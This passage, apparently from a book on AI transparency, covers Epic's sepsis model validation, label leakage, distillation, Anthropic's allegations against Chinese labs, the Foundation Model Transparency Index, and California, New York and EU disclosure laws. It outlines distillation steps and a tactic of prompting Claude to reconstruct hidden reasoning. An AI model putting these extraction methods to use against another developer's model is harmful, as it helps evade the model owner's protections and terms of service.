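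Michigan's specificity was 83%. Among 1,000 patients with a sepsis rate of 7%, the model flags 33% of the 70 who have sepsis, or about 23, and 17% of the 930 who don't, or about 158. The positive predictive value is 23/181, or nearly 13%. The study's figure was 12% because the exact rate was slightly below 7%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, other rates would give quite different values:

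| Share of patients with sepsis | Positive predictive value | Alerts for each true case found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 26 |
| 7% | 13% | 8 |
| 15% | 26% | 4 |
| 30% | 45% | 2 |

An alert was about 1.9 times (33/17) as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without it. This likelihood ratio is the same in every row, and it is low, since an alert didn't quite double the odds that a patient had sepsis.

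In practice, a model's sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital with a high sepsis rate might therefore gain less than the table suggests.

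### Why the figures differed

Epic and the Michigan team used different definitions of sepsis. Epic trained its model on hospital billing codes, and Andrew Wong, the Michigan study's first author, told MedCity News that the model had in effect learned "which patients will be billed for sepsis". The Michigan team counted patients who met the criteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use to track sepsis. They also counted patients with a diagnostic code if two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure appeared within six hours of each other. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based only on billing codes was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

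They also disagreed about when sepsis begins. Epic dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team dated it to when the patient met clinical criteria. The onset matters because an early-warning study should count only the scores that came before it. But doctors often act on suspicion before a patient meets any formal criteria, so even a study that stops counting once the criteria are met can include scores that came too late to help.

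This matters more if the model's inputs reflect what doctors already suspect, a problem called label leakage. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. An extreme example is a model whose only input is whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected sepsis. If doctors order the test for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it, the model has an AUC of 0.85. Before doctors order any tests, every patient has the same score and the AUC is 0.5, because the model has no information beyond the doctors' own judgement.

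Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in Epic's model. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a marker of poor blood flow) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They took each patient's highest score over three different periods:

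| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the hospital are the same in every row, but the AUC falls from very good to slightly worse than guessing. In the last row, the positive predictive value is no higher than the overall sepsis rate, so an alert at that stage gave doctors no useful information. Excluding only the scores that followed a blood culture order lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Excluding only those that followed an order for fluids lowered it to 0.61. This fits the leakage explanation, since doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

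Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Records contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. On this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's loss would have happened without leakage. Using each patient's highest score may also have exaggerated the fall. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours. If the study counted every score from those longer stays, the patients without sepsis had many more chances to reach a high one.

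Differences between hospitals may explain much of the remaining gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) later tested the original model at four health systems with a single method and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 could therefore have been accurate for the hospitals it tested but too high for Michigan. The model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) analysed 145,885 visits and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

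### Epic's reply

In 2021 Epic said that the Michigan analysis left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also said that the threshold of 6 was fairly low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that a higher threshold would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

However, the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital used it for real alerts. With a higher threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 33% of cases, and its AUC would have been the same.

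According to TechTarget, Epic emphasised the 183 patients whom the model might have caught when doctors had not. The researchers presented the same number as evidence of low sensitivity. An earlier alert could have been extremely valuable to those patients. Whether that justified nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how long each one takes to check and how many real warnings staff start to ignore.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and customers could read accuracy results on a private website. Epic was much more open about its model than Northpointe was about COMPAS. But patients and outside researchers could not see those results, and the Michigan researchers complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". The researchers did not need the formula for their own study, and any large customer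 could have done the same. They needed only the medical records and the scores the model had already given every patient during normal care.

Some evidence favoured Epic. The company cited a preprint in which the University of Colorado's health system found the model more accurate than the early warning score in use there. Kennedy's *Epic Sepsis Model Predictions May Have Limited Clinical Utility* mentions another study in which the model beat simpler bedside scores but did not give warnings early enough.

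MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department that showed the alerts to both doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for others. Patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics significantly faster and had more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, argued that studies of the score in isolation don't reflect how hospitals use it. A mediocre alert can still help if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare a drug sooner. But another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics for patients with sepsis, so the benefit may depend on what staff do with the alerts.

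### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the weighted sum with a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, by the news site STAT, cited company documents showing that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it on patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* said that doctors from leading health care organisations had helped the company choose it.

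The 2026 study, again with Andrew Wong as first author, tested the new version in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. All four had first trained it on their own records. To make the results comparable, the researchers set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC before sepsis onset | AUC before clinicians acted | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
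|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's own AUC for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and this time independent researchers broadly confirmed the developer's figures. The researchers cite a February 2025 video call with two Epic employees as the source for Epic's figures. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly when the study excluded scores recorded after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, a test the old version had failed.

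The table also shows that a model's specificity can affect the share of correct alerts more than the disease rate does. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, which by itself would have made a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts correct. But the share was larger, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's.

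The last column leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that the alerts could have inflated the measured accuracy. The study identified suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. The sepsis rate did not rise after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

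Most alerts are still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays and reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version, with about six false alerts for every true one. The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. A patient-level analysis uses each patient's highest score, while a prediction-level analysis treats every score as a separate forecast, for example of whether sepsis will begin within four hours. The median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues switched to four-hour forecasts, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and sepsis followed within four hours of one in every 69 high scores. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a patient, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any alert more accurate.

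Even Sepsis-3 may set the onset too late. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition. The new version's median warning time before that point ranged from about two to ten hours, depending on the health system. So for some patients, an alert that counts as early in a study would come after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment.

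According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one. The 2026 study was not designed to show whether either version saves lives.

### When outsiders have no data

Michigan could test Epic's model because it had both the scores and the patients' records. Researchers outside a company often have neither. *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* (Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 1,342 studies of AI in critical care, 85% of which did not make their data available. Cynthia Rudin, who had earlier tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, co-wrote the article.

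Their main example is a claim by Apple. An Apple Watch shines light into the wrist to record how blood flow changes with each heartbeat. Apple's researchers trained a model on recordings from about 141,000 volunteers and reported that it could estimate a person's age with an average error of 3.2 years. Later papers reported errors as low as 2.4 years. Other research groups had typically achieved errors of seven to ten years. Apple has not released the recordings or the model.

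Karpurapu and colleagues therefore trained their own models on similar recordings from 170,624 people in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Their best model had an average error of 5.2 years, compared with 7.0 years for guessing the average age for everyone. They called their results only marginally better than that guess and questioned whether Apple's figure was biologically plausible.

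This is weak evidence that Apple was wrong. The UK Biobank recordings came from the finger and contained a single pulse per person, whereas Apple had repeated wrist recordings over up to three years. A model with much less information should do worse. An improvement from 7.0 to 5.2 years is also a 25% reduction in error, which is more than marginal. Karpurapu and colleagues suggest that the result also casts doubt on Apple's detection of atrial fibrillation, a dangerous irregular heartbeat, but they describe estimating age and detecting atrial fibrillation as totally different problems. Their stronger argument is about access, because nobody outside Apple can tell whether it made a remarkable discovery or a simple mistake, such as letting information about age leak into the inputs.

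They propose a few large, carefully prepared public datasets and tests like those NIST has run on companies' face recognition systems. These would be expensive. Access to the UK Biobank costs £3,000 for three years, and researchers must run their models on its cloud platform, where 48 hours on one large machine costs another £94. Those sums are modest for a company but can add up for an academic team that needs to repeat an experiment many times.

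Privacy is the other difficulty. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* warns that the agreements researchers sign before downloading health data are hard to enforce. Temporarily suspending access is a weak deterrent, and many repositories can't monitor what users do. One answer is a trusted research environment, where researchers analyse the data on the repository's computers and take away only their results. But Karpurapu and colleagues complain about much the same arrangement at the UK Biobank, and better protection for patients makes independent checks slower and more expensive.

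### Testing rival products side by side

A buyer choosing between products needs to know how they perform on the same patients. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues compared seven AI systems that screen eye images for damage caused by diabetes, made by five companies. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and the results were worse than the companies had reported from their own tests. But the companies had asked for anonymity, so hospitals could not tell which products were much worse than others.

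Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare this to publishing a successful cancer drug trial without naming the drug. They propose that researchers define the medical task, invite every company with an approved product for it, and test all the products on images that no participating company used in development. The researchers would register the study in advance and set the required sensitivity and specificity before seeing any results. Only companies that agreed to be named in the published results could take part, and the report would list every company invited.

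These rules address several of the choices that made the sepsis figures hard to compare. Every product is tested on the same patients, using the same definition of disease and the same standard. No company can withdraw a bad result after seeing it, though it can still refuse to take part. Cleland and colleagues accept that such refusals could bias the sample, and that a firm with good data of its own takes a commercial risk by submitting to another test. Publishing the list of invitations would at least show buyers which companies had declined.

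Their proposal conflicts slightly with the call for public datasets. Once a dataset is public, developers can train on it, so it no longer provides a fair test of their products. Researchers would need to keep some data back for testing. If they also ran the companies' software on their own computers, this would help protect privacy, because the patient records would never have to leave.

Alicja Rudnicka and colleagues have already done a study like this for England's diabetic eye screening programme, using an ethnically diverse set of the programme's own images. They published the results and shared them with the officials who decide which systems to buy. A national programme has a good chance of persuading companies to accept such terms because its contract is worth a lot of money. A single hospital buying a sepsis alert has less bargaining power, but it can still compare the alerts with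 its own records, as Michigan did.

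## Frontier AI laboratories: what they stopped publishing and what laws now require

Anyone can question a chatbot, so the language model behind it is easier to test than a hospital's sepsis alert. Finding out how the developer made the model is much harder. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier AI laboratories, used to describe their methods in research papers. Since 2023 several have published much less, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure.

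### From the GPT-4 report to hidden reasoning

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the collections of text used to train it. *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, gave the new model's exam and benchmark scores but omitted its architecture, number of parameters, hardware, training data, training method and training compute (the number of calculations that training took). OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and that it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

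Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023) in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it didn't want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily be very harmful. On this account, safety explained little of what OpenAI withheld in 2023. The company also kept GPT-4's carbon footprint secret, though publishing it would hardly help anyone build a dangerous model, beyond giving a rough clue to how much computing the training took.

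OpenAI's staff did describe some methods in general terms. When Kahn asked how the company had made GPT-4 invent fewer facts, Sutskever replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Two colleagues added that a larger model and more data had helped, and that OpenAI had spent about six months refining the model, partly with people's ratings of its answers. Rivals could copy little from these descriptions, but outsiders also couldn't check which change had reduced the number of invented facts.

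In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI showed users a summary of these steps but withheld the full text, citing competitive advantage among other reasons. Users could still check the answer, but they had less information for working out how the model had gone wrong.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had also made research papers harder to publish and had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Google had some reason to regret its earlier openness. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that GPT models use, and OpenAI used it to build products that now compete with Google's.

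### How distillation works

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how the developer made it. The usual steps for training one model, the student, on the replies of another, the teacher, are:

1. The copier chooses a skill, such as writing software, and prepares a large number of prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies.
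3. It throws away poor replies, such as programs that don't run.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining replies when it receives the same prompts.
5. It may then set the student new tasks and have the teacher grade the attempts, so that the student learns from the grades.

In the fourth step, the student goes through each of the teacher's replies one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that the teacher actually wrote, training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

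loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Suppose a reply has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is then 0.09, and the loss (using natural logarithms) is 2.4. If training raises the second token's probability to 0.6, the probability of the whole reply rises to 0.27 and the loss drops to 1.3. After training on millions of replies, the student writes much like the teacher on that kind of task.

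Some teacher models also output the probabilities they gave each candidate token, which lets a copier use fewer queries. A copier who sees only text would have to ask the same question about 100 times to estimate a 70% probability to within nine percentage points. The copying experiment that Price and Rai described relied on a similar disclosure.

Written reasoning is probably even more useful to a copier. If a student model gets each step of a twenty-step problem right 80% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in only about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), so a copier who has only the teacher's final answer must generate nearly 90 attempts, on average, to get one success to learn from. With the teacher's full working, the student can learn from all twenty steps at once. Hiding o1's reasoning therefore gave OpenAI some protection against copying.

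### Anthropic's allegations of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
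| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of software tools |

Some of the requests were designed to extract reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces training examples even if the developer hides the original reasoning. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. MiniMax was still collecting replies when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

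Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic said it was highly confident that it had identified the laboratories, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

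The evidence is detailed, but it comes from the accuser, Anthropic, which published totals and descriptions. Outsiders would need the underlying records to confirm who sent the requests. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. It is also unclear how much of the conduct was illegal. Fortune (2026) described the allegation as a violation of corporate law, whereas Anthropic cited its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic acknowledged that laboratories commonly and legitimately use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models.

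Anthropic, which has long supported American controls on exports of advanced chips, also concluded that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for those controls. The number of exchanges can't establish the first claim, because it measures how much the laboratories asked, not how much their models improved. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged 2,000 words, they would total 300 million words, while developers typically train a large model on trillions. The exchanges would be far too little text to build a model from nothing, but they could noticeably improve a model in a particular skill. Measuring that improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied replies.

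### Which disclosures would help a competitor

A competitor can distil a model using only its replies, which the developer sells to every customer, but one building a similar model from the beginning needs to know how the developer did it. A disclosure that helps one of these competitors can therefore be useless to the other.

| Information | Value for distilling the model | Value for building a rival model |
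|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | High | Some |
| Probabilities of each next token | High | Little |
| Architecture and training method | Little | High |
| Names of data sources, cleaning methods | Little | Often high |
| Broad types of data | None | Little |
| Training compute or energy use | None | Some, as a guide to the scale required |
| Results of safety and accuracy tests | Little | Little |

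The details that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report would have been little help to someone distilling the model, so the 2026 allegations don't justify leaving them out. Sutskever was concerned about rivals building their own models, who could have avoided months of failed experiments if they had known the architecture and training method. That concern is a much weaker reason to withhold broad facts about the data, and a weaker one still to withhold test results.

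Developers' behaviour also suggests that they have reasons for secrecy besides fear of copying. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have let anyone, including competitors, download some of their models, yet they disclose little about how they made them. Rivals could still learn from those details, but a developer that trained on other people's books or pictures also has reason not to disclose its data, because the owners might sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, brought by authors.

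### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Their index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it publishes enough information. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), groups the indicators into three areas: the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. One indicator is whether the developer discloses its five largest sources of licensed data.

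The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company to submit a report, collected the information themselves for six that didn't prepare one, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices. Companies earned points for publishing information, whether or not it was true or described a good practice. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

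The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM was the only company that gave outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data and let external parties such as auditors see it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

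The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average Index score fell from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, a drop of 6 points instead of 17. Most of the remaining drop came from changes in which companies were included. Four companies with an average below 22 joined, and five that had averaged more than 60 left. Of the nine that stayed, IBM and Writer, which also sells to businesses, improved a great deal, but the other seven fell by nearly 15 points on average, including 37 for Mistral, 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI.

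Even these comparisons reflect changes in the test as well as changes in the companies. The 2025 edition was the first to alter the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team raised the standard for several of them. Measuring how much this lowered the scores would require rescoring the companies on the old indicators.

Whether a company submits a report to the Index can also affect its score. In 2024 companies could earn points by including unpublished facts in their reports, and on average each revealed new information on nearly 17 indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% to 30%. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped preparing reports. Anthropic lost only 5 points, so failing to submit one doesn't necessarily lower a score much. A company that declines to report is still being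 less open, even if its score drops because it made less effort rather than because it adopted a new policy of secrecy.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the scoring: Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

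Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects society. Ten of the thirteen companies gave none of the key information on environmental impact. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Most published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which makes the benchmark scores discussed in the next section harder to interpret.

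The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing and other resources. Business customers may ask for more, and they have more bargaining power than individual subscribers. IBM has disclosed a lot and stayed in business, but its example is weaker evidence of how much disclosure would harm a laboratory competing to have the most capable model.

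### Guessing at training compute

When a developer won't disclose its training compute, outsiders estimate it. A standard approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, 175 billion, and the number of tokens it was trained on, 300 billion. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives an estimate of about 3 × 10²³ operations for training. The largest laboratories publish neither number for most of their newer models, so estimators use indirect clues such as a model's speed, price and performance.

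These clues can mislead. Suppose a new model performs as well as an older design would have with 4 × 10²⁶ training operations. If better training methods have made each operation five times as effective, the developer needed only 8 × 10²⁵. An estimator who doesn't know about the improvement will guess five times too high.

Such an error can matter legally because California's law on catastrophic AI risks applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In this example, the estimator would wrongly conclude that the model exceeded that threshold.

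Energy figures would help outsiders estimate how much compute a developer used. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. If another developer with similar hardware published only its electricity use, outsiders could use that ratio to roughly estimate its compute. This may be one reason so few companies publish energy figures. By 2025 AI21 Labs no longer disclosed either number.

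### California's training-data law

Until recently, almost all disclosure by AI laboratories was voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them by law.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, known as AB 2013, deals with training data. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and to companies of any size. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include:

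- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for datasets that keep changing
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data, which software generates.

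The law exempts certain systems for security, aviation and national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

The summaries that companies have published so far reveal little. OpenAI's covers all its systems together and lists broad categories of data, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, collected since around 2018. An illustrator couldn't learn from it whether a model was trained on a particular drawing. Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic has also published a summary.

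### xAI's trade secret challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary of its data the next day. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the competitive argument for secrecy more fully than OpenAI did in 2023. The company claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and the methods it uses to clean and refine them. If competitors learned which sources they lacked, they would obtain them. Its example was legal data. Most developers would think of using the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source might train a better model, and would lose this advantage if it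 had to name the source. Dataset sizes would help rivals to find gaps in their own training, and cleaning methods would show which data xAI considered most valuable.

The argument is plausible for an unusual source or a clever method, but much less so for the statement that a company used public web pages. xAI also pointed out that courts have issued protective orders to keep AI training data confidential. Those orders show that judges regard such information as sensitive, but they let the other side in a lawsuit see it, whereas AB 2013 requires public disclosure.

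On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). According to PPC Land (2026), xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.

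Martell Chubbs failed to get TrueAllele's source code because he couldn't say specifically why he needed code he had never seen. xAI also lost because it gave too little detail, but unlike Chubbs, it knows what the secrets are, and courts can receive such details under seal.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Courts usually apply a strict test when a government makes a company speak to the public, but a less demanding one for commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which wasn't enough to block the law.

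xAI had argued that consumers care how well a model performs and can't use technical facts about its data, so only competitors would benefit. The judge thought it strained credulity to say that no consumer could make use of them. Researchers and journalists can also study the summaries on the public's behalf. In a brief to the appeals court, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), two AI policy groups and several researchers warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions that leaked into the training. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but a summary as general as OpenAI's would not expose any of these problems.

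California told the appeals court that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified any secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. The two sides would disagree about very little in practice if the state accepted summaries like the ones already posted, but California has not promised to accept xAI's. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and the constitutional questions are open.

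### What the risk laws let developers withhold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers catastrophic risks and has been in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing the risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. The law doesn't require developers to describe a model's architecture or training data.

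SB 53 lets a developer redact information before publication when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, which they don't when a company leaves a bad result out of a sales leaflet. But the developer makes the first decision about what counts as a trade secret, and readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a valuable method or an embarrassing test. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that used redactions to create a false impression would be taking a legal risk.

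New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 let companies redact the public version of their safety plans but allowed the attorney general and state security officials to see almost everything in them. New York later rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely.

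The European Union's AI Act sets different disclosure rules for the public and for officials. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template requires the names of large public datasets and a list of the most heavily used web domains, normally the top 10% by volume of content. This is much more specific than the summaries companies have posted in California, though it doesn't list individual works. Providers can give much less detail about data they licensed privately.

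The Commission's AI Office can also ask most providers for technical documentation covering the architecture, parameter count, training compute and energy use, which includes much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. Officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Cofone and Strandburg recommended similarly restricted disclosure for systems that people might game, and it works equally well when the concern is copying, as long as officials keep the material secure and can assess it. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin fining providers in August 2026.

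## Chatbot leaderboards and benchmarks: choosing which scores to publish

A developer that keeps its model's design and data secret still wants people to know how good the model is, so it publishes scores. Some come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI models, and others come from public leaderboards. The developer can often test several versions of a model on either before choosing which score to publish. In 2025, researchers and developers argued over how much such choices had distorted two of the best-known measures, the LMArena leaderboard and the FrontierMath benchmark.

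### How LMArena ranks chatbots

LMArena began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By May 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025). Visitors keep asking new questions, so a developer can't simply train its model to memorise the answers.

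Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

LMArena's software estimates each model's strength by finding the values that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, and B beats model C in 60% of theirs. Each model is then 1.5 times as strong as the next, which makes A 2.25 times as strong as C. A should therefore win 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of battles against C, even if the two have never met. The leaderboard converts strengths into points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of battles, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

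### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one Meta had released. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd, below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

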